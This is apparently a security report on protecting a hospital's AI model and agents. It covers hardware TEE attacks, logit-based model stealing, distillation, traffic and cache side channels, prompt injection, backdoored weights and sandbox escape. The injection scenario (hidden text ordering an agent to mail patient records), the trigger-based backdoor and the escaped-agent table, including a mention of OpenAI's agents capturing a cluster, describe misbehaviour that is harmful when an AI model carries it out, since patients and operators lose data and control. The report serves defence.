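Before GPUs had confidential modes, researchers designed systems that kept only part of a model in a TEE and sent the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. To hide a value *x*, the TEE adds random noise *r*, and the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W*:

W(x + r) = Wx + Wr

The TEE subtracts *Wr* to get the answer. Calculating *Wr* takes as much work as calculating *Wx*, so these systems calculate it in advance for a limited stock of noise and then reuse the stock. But if the same *r* hides two values, an attacker can subtract one message from the other, and the noise cancels out:

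(x₁ + r) − (x₂ + r) = x₁ − x₂

Real systems mix their noise in more complicated ways, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports that reusing secrets makes these systems vulnerable too. The attack recovered the secrets protecting one layer of a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes, and the method also worked at the scale of 405 billion weights. A second attack bypassed the checks meant to detect a GPU that returns false results. The hospital should therefore prefer a GPU with its own confidential mode to one of these designs, despite the extra cost.

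### Flaws that need new microcode

A host can also exploit flaws in the processor, which the chip maker may be able to fix with new microcode, the built-in instructions that control how the processor works. StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, exploits a flaw in how AMD's chips handle the stack, an area of memory where a program keeps temporary data and records where to continue after finishing a subtask. The processor tracks the current position in the stack with a number called the stack pointer.

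Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that the hypervisor could move the stack pointer inside a protected guest. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the attacker runs code on the same processor core as the guest and changes an undocumented control bit. The guest then reads the wrong data or continues at the wrong point in its program. The German research centre CISPA reports successful attacks on the remote-login program OpenSSH, on sudo, which grants administrator rights, and on RSA keys. The attack shows that a host can take over a guest without decrypting its memory. The flaw affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 chips. AMD blames inadequate access controls and says it has released mitigations (*SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*).

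Skyfall, an attack that a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, reads data left in the processor's cache. According to *SKYFALL*, AMD's processors use a short hash of an item's address to guess where the item is in the cache, and two different addresses can have the same hash.

1. The hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start. By then the processor has put part of the guest's saved state in the cache, and it doesn't clean it up.
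2. The attacker reads an address of its own that has the same hash.
3. The processor briefly works with the guest's data before it notices the mistake, and the attacker can infer that data from small differences in timing.

The team recovered register contents and a disk encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, they changed the guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't make that change and would have to use SEV-Step to stop the guest at the right instruction, which the team considers feasible. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send firmware to server makers in November.

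Most of these examples involve AMD, but Intel has had serious flaws too. In *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, Kovacs (2026) reports that the two companies disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some of the 200 still had no fix.

| Attack | Affected protection or chips | What the host gained | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler (2024) | SEV-SNP and TDX | Logins without a password | Changes to Linux |
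| HyperTheft (2024) | AMD SEV | Weights that work like the originals | Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5; software changes on older chips |
| TDXRay | TDX | Users' prompts | Changes to the tokenizer |
| StackWarp (2026) | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Logins, administrator rights and RSA keys | Microcode |
| Skyfall (2026) | AMD EPYC server chips | Register contents and a disk key | Microcode and firmware |
| Mior (2026) | Zen 5, perhaps Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Guest memory and forged reports | Firmware |

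Refusing machines with old firmware doesn't protect the hospital in the months between the discovery of a vulnerability and its fix, and it doesn't protect against TDXRay at all.

### Attackers with access to the memory modules

Someone who can open the server can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. The attacker can then read all the traffic between them and, with some interposers, interfere with it. Researchers disclosed three such attacks in 2025 and a fourth in September 2026.

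| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under $50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| What the interposer does | Redirects data to other addresses | Records ciphertext | Records ciphertext | Makes writes disappear |
| Main result | Access to SGX memory; false attestation under SEV-SNP | Forged SGX reports | Forged SGX and TDX reports; keys stolen from an AMD guest | Access to TDX guests; forged TDX reports |

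Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the startup checks. Later, "just a flip of a switch" makes it malicious, according to the researchers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It then maps two addresses to the same memory location, which lets the attacker replay old ciphertext or move it between protected and unprotected areas. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, this gave the attacker full access to the plaintext contents of SGX memory.

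In WireTap, a passive attack, researchers recorded ciphertexts, matched them to known data and forged SGX attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how they demonstrated the attack on four blockchain networks. In one case, they used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network and received the secret its members share.

### How TEE.fail stole an Intel signing key

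The two earlier 2025 attacks were on servers with DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed in October 2025 that newer servers with DDR5 are also vulnerable. Earlier work had estimated that monitoring a server's memory traffic cost about $170,000. The team did it on DDR5 for under $1,000, with second-hand equipment and skills within a hobbyist's reach.

The attackers' equipment could watch only one of a server's 16 or more memory channels. But they controlled the host's operating system, as an operator would, so they could place the data they wanted to watch on that channel. They could also pause the protected program at chosen moments and force its data out of the processor's cache into memory.

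Their target was the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel-signed program on which all SGX and TDX attestation on the machine depends. It holds a private signing key that Intel has certified. To sign a message, the program picks a new secret number *k* and calculates a signature with two parts. One is *r*, which depends on *k*. The other is

s = (z + r × d) / k

where *z* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a public number. Anyone who sees the signature knows *r*, *s* and *z*. If they also learn *k*, they can rearrange the formula to find the private key:

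d = (s × k − z) / r

The calculation of *r* leaks *k*. The program splits *k* into small groups of bits and uses each group to pick an entry from a table it has just built. If each group has four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* requires 64 lookups. Because the encryption is deterministic, Chuang and colleagues could record the ciphertext of every entry as the program built the table, then match the ciphertext of each entry the program used against those records. Each match revealed another group of bits. They needed to watch only one signature to get the key.

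With that key they could sign reports for any SGX or TDX workload, including ones that ran without protection. They made a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level, "UpToDate". *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. The machine was fully updated, so even a customer who required recent firmware would have accepted the report.

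### AI workloads that only appeared protected

Chuang and colleagues then tested the consequences for AI services by attacking dstack, a set of tools from Phala for running software with few changes in TDX machines. They used forged TDX reports to present an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one for interactive notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection.

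The researchers used a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU elsewhere, so they did not have to break the GPU. The customer was relying on TDX to show that the GPU and the virtual machine belonged together. An attacker who did this to the hospital could receive the key to the model weights and read every patient record the hospital sent, while the hospital's software showed two valid reports.

Better protection for Intel's signing key would not have been enough, because in another test the team took a private key directly from Secret Network's enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key. They also extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 chip. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it restricts only the hypervisor, and the interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the memory connection.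 OpenSSL's code already followed AMD's recommended precautions against side channels, but the same value still produced the same ciphertext.

### DDRop and the missing check for freshness

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of replay protection. When its interposer discards a write, the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which someone might notice, but this one is small, runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Once it is installed, the attacker can carry out the rest of the attack from software.

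On TDX, the attacker prepares old ciphertext in memory and waits for the TDX Module to clear that area for a new page table. The interposer discards the clearing write, so the old ciphertext remains and decrypts into page-table entries the attacker has chosen. The attacker's confidential virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

The researchers used this to switch a victim's machine into debug mode. They couldn't write a chosen value to the victim's settings, which the processor encrypts with a different key, but random data had a 50% chance of setting the debug bit. The hypervisor could then copy the victim's memory in readable form. Afterward, the researchers restored the original ciphertext, and the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged.

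Intel recommends its optional cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode also stops DDRop from changing another customer's machine. It doesn't stop attackers from changing the measurement of their own machine, because the ciphertext they write there is encrypted with the right key. They can still start a malicious image that passes attestation as an approved one, so the mode helps customers already on the server more than customers deciding whether to trust it.

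### Should the vendors defend against physical attacks?

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement confirms that the attack extends to 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6, but says Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope.

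Chuang and colleagues object that many customers buy the technology so that they don't have to trust the operator. The chip makers designed server TEEs for data centers and rely on the operator to guard the building. But some blockchain networks accept any machine in the world that passes attestation, so the operator may own the machine, keep it at home and profit from reading its contents. Companies that run such services had often replied that physical attacks needed a specialised laboratory and expensive equipment.

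The new prices largely refute that argument. An attack that costs $170,000 is worthwhile only against valuable targets, but almost anyone who can get to the server can afford one that needs $159 in parts. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that those with access could include a rogue technician or contractor, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, or an authority that can legally compel access.

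Intel and AMD are right about what they promised, but the researchers better explain why people buy confidential computing. It still helps protect the hospital against remote attackers, who can't install an interposer, but current chips don't protect it from the operator as a company or from a government with power over the operator.

### Remedies and whom they rely on

New memory encryption would be the most direct remedy, because the customer would not have to trust anyone besides the chip maker. Producing a different ciphertext at each write would defeat the dictionaries used in WireTap and TEE.fail. To defeat DDRop, the processor would also have to track which version is current, because the old ciphertext would still decrypt. Early SGX did both, but only for small amounts of memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has ruled out fixing current processors with new microcode, so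 the hospital would have to wait for new chips. They call for more research on encryption that works at server scale.

The other remedies leave the hardware as it is and try to establish where it is or who controls it.

| Remedy | What the customer can check | Whom the customer has to trust, besides the chip maker |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | The report comes from a chip on the list | Whoever compiles the list and guards the machines |
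| Owner's certificate (Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, or *TEE Anchor*) | A named organisation claims the chip | That organisation |
| Provider's signing key (AMD) | The machine belongs to a cloud provider registered with AMD | The cloud provider |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The protected machine is tied to a security chip that the provider has certified | The provider and the security chip |
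| Proof of Cloud | A shared register links the chip to a physical location | A majority of the register's members and the evidence they accept |

The first two work because each processor has a unique identifier, and Intel's certificate ties a signing key to the chip it came from. A report forged with a stolen key therefore carries that chip's identifier, and a customer who checks for a different machine's identifier will reject it. WireTap similarly recommends that blockchain networks require new machines to get permission before joining.

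*TEE Anchor* lets any organisation sign the identifiers of its own processors, and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs. The extra check took about five milliseconds. The organisation can also withdraw its approval of a machine without waiting for the chip maker. Intel's version works similarly but covers only SGX and TDX. AMD's provider key covers only SEV-SNP and is meant for cloud companies.

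Data Center Execution Assurance uses a separate security chip (a TPM) or a virtual version of one. This ties the workload to a machine the provider has certified, but it adds another component that can fail. Researchers have extracted keys from some TPMs without physical access. Reading a signed report from a TPM also takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

All of these help the hospital against an outsider with a stolen key or a reseller running machines in an unguarded room, but they help much less against the operator. The hospital chose confidential computing so that it wouldn't have to trust the operator, and an owner's certificate requires it to trust what the operator says about who can enter the building. *TEE Anchor* explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines.

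Proof of Cloud comes closest to an independent check. Its member organisations keep a shared register, where they add entries by majority vote and cannot rewrite existing ones. Evidence for an entry can include a visit by a member or a tamper-evident radio tag. A visit confirms where the machine is on one day, but an interposer takes only minutes to install, so the hospital would also need to know who has opened the server since.

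## Leaks and attacks through permitted inputs and outputs

Even if the sandboxes work and nobody breaks into the hardware, the hospital's model has to accept questions and return answers, and its agent has to read documents and query the database. Attackers can use these permitted inputs and outputs to copy the model's abilities, learn about patients, or change what the model and the agent do.

### Reading a model's width from its scores

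A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. Its last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers that sums up the text so far. The length of that list is the model's hidden width, which developers often keep secret because it hints at the model's total size. If *g* is the list and *W* is the table of weights in the last layer, the scores are

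z = W × g

*W* has one row for each token and one column for each number in *g*. Every set of scores is therefore a weighted sum of *W*'s columns, so the number of linearly independent sets cannot exceed the number of columns.

A toy model with four tokens and a width of two might give a list (*a*, *b*) the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*.

| Prompt | Internal list (secret) | Scores the attacker sees |
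|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 5 |

The third row of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any further row will also be a combination of the first two, so the stack of outputs has rank 2. That rank is the width, which the attacker has found without seeing *W* or any of the internal lists.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on real models. Rounding errors blur the pattern, so the researchers looked for the point where more prompts added nothing significant. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, this happened at almost exactly 2,048, the model's true width. The same outputs also revealed *W*, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

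Commercial services did not return every score. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to tokens of their choice. An attacker could add a large bias *B* to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a reference token *R*. For each of the four, the difference between the original scores was

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

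where *y* stands for the log-probabilities that the service reported. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered all the scores relative to *R*.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of a GPT-3.5 model for about $200 and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost $2,000. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

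OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. A service can remove the bias setting, refuse to combine it with log-probabilities, or add noise to the scores. Each of these defenses hurts some customers, because some use biases to control a model's output and others need log-probabilities to check for a substituted model.

Neither protection helps here. The attacker runs no code on the server, so a sandbox has nothing to confine. Confidential computing keeps *W* in protected memory but has to release the results computed from *W*.

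### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models, but some also use competitors' models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a per-account limit would have to be very low to stop the collection.

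In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers that hide customers' details, and shared premium subscriptions, and switched routes automatically when one was blocked. According to the agencies, this made developing a leading model much faster and cheaper. The agencies have an obvious interest in the matter, but the method is well established.

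An egress limit does little against distillation, because the outputs used for training are small compared with the model's weights and leave as ordinary replies to customers. At about 4.5 characters per token, a billion tokens of English take up 4.5 GB, less than half a percent of the size of a 1 TB model.

Some campaigns try to extract a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often withhold this text because it is especially useful for training a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that manipulated conversations to extract this reasoning. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

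OpenAI has since made its models more resistant to these attacks. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's internal tests, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If the lower rate held outside the tests, a campaign of a million attempts would still succeed about 2,000 times. Withholding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from using it to check an answer.

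Providers can also check customers' identities and look for accounts that behave alike. Identity checks make signing up harder, and looking for similar accounts requires examining customers' traffic. If the hospital runs a licensed model in a confidential virtual machine, the model owner can't see the hospital's questions. The owner can build a limit on requests into the approved image, but otherwise has to rely on the licence to stop the hospital from distilling the model.

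### What the size of an encrypted reply reveals

Chat services usually send a reply a few tokens at a time so that people can start reading at once. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length:

encrypted size = size of the text + a constant

If each packet carries one word plus a constant 100 bytes, packets of 105, 106 and 107 bytes carry words of five, six and seven letters. "Acute kidney failure" fits these lengths, as do many other phrases, and an attacker can use a language model to pick the likely ones. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used this method to reconstruct 27% of replies and infer the topic of 53%.

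McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify conversation topics directly from the sequence of packet sizes and delays. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on versions of the question held back from training. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure of how well it found the target conversations without false alarms, where 100% is perfect.

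McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, a spy could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on a target topic with no false alarms if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic. Their experiment was too small to establish this. It included 11,716 unrelated questions, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, even if the spy found 20% of the target conversations, only one flagged conversation in six would be about the topic. The method clearly works when the topic is common, as a particular illness might be in a specialist clinic.

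They tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models did:

| Fix | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra traffic |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger jumps |
| Send fake packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

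Sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while other providers declined or never replied. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes current attacks impractical, although better attacks could change that.

More recent work has extended these attacks to agents. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. From packet sizes, directions and timing, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and sorted prompts into six categories with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. For groups of agents working together, it distinguished ten kinds of task, including clinical reasoning, with up to 90.7% accuracy. These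 figures may be too high for real traffic, because the exchanges used only 60 different prompts and the classifier chose from a fixed list of possibilities.

A confidential virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because it sends its encrypted packets through the host's network card, where the operator can measure them. An internet provider or someone on the hospital's Wi-Fi can measure them too. A sandbox doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the size or timing of the model's replies. The strongest defence is to pad every reply to the same size and send it on a fixed schedule. The delay would matter little for an agent's overnight jobs, but a doctor would have to wait longer to start reading.

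### Caches that several customers share

Model servers cache some of their computation on recent prompts. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server reuses that computation and starts replying sooner. If customers share the cache, one of them can infer from a fast reply that somebody else has recently sent the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in autumn 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt that began with the same 95%, and compared the response times with those for new prompts. Seven providers shared a cache among unrelated customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

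The simplest fix is to give each customer a separate cache. The server mixes a value unique to the customer, called a salt, into the labels it uses to find cached text, so one customer's prompts never match another's. But the server then has to repeat more work. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that this kind of isolation raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion weights under moderate load.

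Yan and Zhang propose keeping the shared cache and hiding its effects. Their system, Mirage, counts how many different continuations customers try after the same sensitive text. When the count passes a threshold, Mirage delays the replies so they look uncached, while the GPU continues other work at full speed.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, show why delaying the reply may not be enough:

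1. The attacker sends a burst of short requests, then a guess at the victim's text, then more short requests.
2. If the text is in the cache, the server skips the work of processing it, and every request waiting behind the guess finishes earlier.
3. The attacker counts how many processing steps the later requests took and never needs to time the reply to the guess.

In one test, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The researchers then replayed real customer traffic at up to half of a server's capacity. With a single guess, an attacker could tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was cached, with an "advantage" of at least 0.98. The advantage is the chance of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance of giving that answer when it isn't. To cut it to 0.1, random delays added to every reply would have to average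 between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds, depending on the attack.

Mirage is probably vulnerable to Sun and Xiao's attack, because the GPU time it saves still lets requests queued behind the guess run sooner. But Yan and Zhang designed it mainly to stop a different attack, in which someone reconstructs an unknown text through many guesses. Sun and Xiao's attacker must already know the whole text and learns only whether someone has used it.

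In one of Sun and Xiao's tests, a victim's questions made the system fetch passages from a document collection, and an attacker tried to tell which of four passages the system had fetched first. The attacker, who knew when the victim was asking, was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% when it was at half capacity. If the passages were treatment guidelines, knowing which one was fetched first would suggest a diagnosis.

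Sun and Xiao also prove that any speedup a customer gets from other customers' text leaks some information about that text. They recommend a separate cache for each group that needs to be kept apart. This matters if the hospital buys access through a reseller, because the provider may treat all the reseller's clients as one account. A model server that only the hospital uses prevents this leak to outsiders, and the hospital's doctors can still get faster responses from one another's cached text.

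Confidential computing doesn't separate customers who use the same model server, because the hardware treats the server and everything it holds as one workload. A sandbox around the server doesn't separate them either.

### Logs written by the application itself

A program can have a valid attestation report and still log the hospital's prompts. A developer may have added the logging to investigate errors or count users, and the hardware treats the log like any other output.

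Confidential computing can make this kind of leak more likely. The Confidential Computing Consortium points out that many standard monitoring tools inspect a program's memory from outside, which the hardware prevents. Developers therefore have to run monitoring code inside the protected area and send its findings out. If those findings include the text of a failed request, they leak the patient data in it.

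Tool servers are another weak point. Many agents connect to their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Consortium warns that MCP makes authentication optional and that some package managers accept unsigned MCP software. A tool server may therefore download unchecked code each time it starts, and if the server runs inside the protected area, that code can read the agent's data.

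Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting the data's owner trace where the data goes inside the program and confirm that nothing saves or copies it unnecessarily. They also advise removing every library the program doesn't need. The hospital could go further and limit the logs to times, error codes and counts. Faults would then take longer to diagnose, because engineers couldn't see the prompt that caused them. A sandbox with no network or disk access would stop the log from leaving, but most services need some way to report problems.

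### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Suppose the hospital receives a referral letter in which white text on a white background tells the agent to look up the patient's full record and include it in the reply to the sender. The agent is allowed to read records and answer letters. The credential broker receives a valid request, and the network proxy receives a message to a permitted mail server.

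Forough and colleagues explain why ordinary access control handles prompt injection badly. In most software, the code determines what the program does, and the data can't change the code. A language model's actions depend on the text it reads, so a document can change what it does. Checking where the document came from doesn't solve this, because a genuine sender or an attested tool server can still pass on harmful text.

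In 2025, the EchoLeak attack showed that a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Forough and colleagues' 2026 survey also cites tests in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands ran successfully on agents without a sandbox. A sandbox reduces the damage from such commands, but it can't block the reply to the referral letter without also blocking the agent's normal work.

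The problem gets worse when agents delegate tasks to one another. The doctor's original request exists only as text, and each agent can misread it or pick up an injected instruction. Attestation can show which program ran at each stage, but not whether the final action is what the doctor wanted.

Filters for suspicious instructions help, but attackers can reword their text to get past them. The hospital gets more dependable protection by limiting what a misled agent can do. For example, one agent could read incoming letters without access to any records, and a second could look up records but send nothing outside the hospital. Staff could approve each outgoing message that contains patient data. Approval takes staff time, and people who approve hundreds of messages a day will probably stop reading them carefully, so the hospital should require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

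### Weights that were harmful before they were loaded

Someone who can influence a model's training can give it a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. The hospital's model might answer normally until a record contains a certain phrase, then recommend the wrong dose or write a script that copies data. Forough and colleagues note that a poisoned model will pass attestation and run exactly as its weights specify. Checking the weights against a published hash won't reveal the poisoning if it happened before the owner computed the hash, and it won't detect bit flips in GPU memory after the check.

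Testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token sequences. A sandbox can limit the damage from a malicious script that the model writes, but it cannot stop the model from giving a doctor the wrong dose.

The useful checks have to come earlier, while the model is being made. Forough and colleagues suggest recording where a model came from and how its developers fine-tuned it, and running integrity checks before deployment. This adds work for the model owner, which may also be reluctant to disclose its training data. Even complete records wouldn't prove that the data was clean, so for decisions such as doses the hospital also needs a check that doesn't depend on the model. A pharmacist or a conventional dose calculator could provide one, though this would use up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

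## Using both protections when neither side trusts the other

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the machine has the same powers as a dishonest administrator, so the hospital can't plan for hostile code and hostile hosts separately.

### An escaped workload as a hostile host

Suppose the hospital's model shares a server with another tenant's agent. The agent exploits a flaw in the hypervisor, escapes from its virtual machine and gains root on the host. It can now read the memory of every ordinary virtual machine on the server, change their disks and watch their network traffic. Even if the operator is honest, the hospital's model is now running on a hostile host. ANSSI notes in its list of attackers that a tenant who escapes a sandbox may gain an administrator's privileges.

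An attacker who reaches a host's kernel can also move across the cluster, list its workloads and take over the cluster's management software, according to Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure. OpenAI's agents did much of this in July 2026.

Confidential computing suits this case well, because an escaped agent controls the host's software but has no physical access to the server. The table covers the case where the hospital's model runs in a confidential virtual machine on the captured server.

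| What the escaped agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Read weights or patient records from memory | Fails, unless the agent can exploit a flaw in the chip |
| Start a fake model server to collect prompts | Fails, if the hospital's software checks attestation reports properly |
| Read an unencrypted disk or log | Succeeds |
| Observe memory access patterns and message sizes | Mostly succeeds |
| Use a database password stolen elsewhere | Succeeds |
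| Shut the model down | Succeeds |

The exception in the first row matters because StackWarp and similar attacks need only software. A model that can exploit kernel flaws may therefore also be able to reproduce them on an unpatched machine.

Where the owners of other workloads keep their keys also matters. NVIDIA lists theft from a cluster's ordinary secret store among the dangers its confidential design prevents. Confidential computing would have protected a secret that OpenAI's agents read in the cluster they captured only if the cluster's administrators couldn't read it either.

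### Three ways to combine the protections

A confidential virtual machine is already a kind of sandbox. The hypervisor can't read the machine's memory but still controls how much memory and which devices it gets, so the code inside is confined much as it would be in an ordinary virtual machine. This protects both sides without extra software and works well if everything inside comes from one party. But if the agent's scripts run beside the model server, a single flaw in the guest's kernel may let the scripts read the model's weights.

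The hospital could add a sandbox inside the confidential machine. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) describes a realistic example in which SEV-SNP keeps the hypervisor out and gVisor confines a model server that an attacker may have compromised. A small monitor with higher privileges than the guest kernel protects users' private keys from that kernel. This design limits the damage from a compromised program, but the model and the untrusted code still depend on the same guest kernel and processor.

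Running the model and the agent's code on separate machines means they no longer share a kernel. To reach the model, a script would have to escape through the hypervisor and then defeat the memory protection around the model. If the two run on different servers, it would also have to cross the network. The hospital pays for more machines and has to attest each one, but I/O between them is light because the model and the scripts mostly exchange text.

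### Kata Containers and Confidential Containers

Kata Containers is open-source software that runs each pod (a group of containers managed as one unit) in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Its developers originally wanted to protect the host from the code inside, as Edgeless Systems' *confidential containers* explains. In Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for agent workloads, operators can switch Kata on with a single setting, as the project's documentation, *Kata Containers Isolation*, shows.

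Confidential Containers builds on Kata and puts the pod in a confidential virtual machine. In Kata, software on the host manages the pod by sending commands to a helper program inside it. A hostile host could misuse those commands, so in confidential mode the helper checks each one against a policy stored inside the virtual machine. The policy also lists checksums of the expected container images. CNCF's *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* identifies this command channel as the main interface between the trusted and untrusted sides.

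Confidential Containers also adds attestation, using an outside program called Trustee as both verifier and key service, according to Arm's *Confidential Containers*. Trustee's rules for releasing secrets should cover the command policy as well as the image, because otherwise the host could supply a policy that permits everything.

The Confidential Computing Consortium recommends combining Kata, which isolates agents from the host, with Confidential Containers, which protects the credentials and data the agents handle. However, running Kata's virtual machines locally requires a physical server or nested virtualisation, the feature behind the Januscape and Zapscape escapes. Kata can instead have the cloud provider create a separate virtual machine for each pod, which avoids nesting but sends the host's commands across the provider's network.

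### Confining code that may leak what it processes

Sometimes the untrusted code has to handle the secret data. The hospital might want to use a company's disease-prediction program without showing the company its records, while the company refuses to reveal the program. Memory encryption doesn't stop the program from sending the records out. Even without a network connection, the program could leak them to the host, for example by reading 1 KB from a file for each 0 bit and 2 KB for each 1 bit.

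Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Ryoan*, addressed this with a sandbox inside an SGX enclave:

1. The hardware attests the sandbox, which then loads the company's program and checks that its instructions can't reach outside the sandbox.
2. The sandbox reads the whole request before the program sees any of it.
3. The program works on files held in memory, so the host doesn't see it open or read them.
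4. The sandbox pads or cuts the answer to a length that depends only on the length of the request.
5. It restores the program to its original state, so nothing from this request remains for the next.

The hospital's program couldn't learn from one patient to the next under these rules. Resetting also slowed small jobs. A disease-prediction test took more than five times as long as usual, partly because each request needed only about a millisecond of real work.

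Later designs protect larger workloads. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) treats both the operating system in a confidential virtual machine and the service running on it as untrusted. A small monitor takes over the kernel's most sensitive jobs, such as changing page tables, and blocks the sandboxed program from making system calls. Several sandboxes can share a read-only copy of a model. With eight sandboxes and a 4 GB model, sharing cut memory use from about 36 GB to 8 GB.

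*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets several parties combine programs and data. Each program runs as WebAssembly, a portable format in which code can use only the resources it has been given. The attestation report covers a manifest that lists the parties, the permitted connections between programs and the permitted outputs.

Another option is to give every agent its own confidential machine, but *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) measured start-up times of about 18 seconds and cites a limit of roughly 500 such machines per AMD server. The paper's system, Omega, puts many sandboxed agents in one confidential machine and used about a tenth of the memory.

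| Design | Added running time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ryoan, on SGX | 27% to 419% | The same programs on ordinary Linux |
| Erebor, on Intel TDX | 4.5% to 13.2% | The same programs in a confidential virtual machine |
| Omega, on AMD SEV-SNP and an H100 | 36% per agent step | Ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU |
| 2cVM, on AMD SEV-SNP | 6% for arithmetic; about 100% for database lookups | An ordinary virtual machine |

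These designs can't be ranked by speed because their baselines differ. Hunt and colleagues also emulated part of their hardware, and Erebor doesn't support GPUs. 2cVM's database result is the more relevant one for scripts that search patient records. Computing directly on encrypted data would remove the need to trust the hardware, but in Thijsman and colleagues' test it was about 100,000 times slower than 2cVM.

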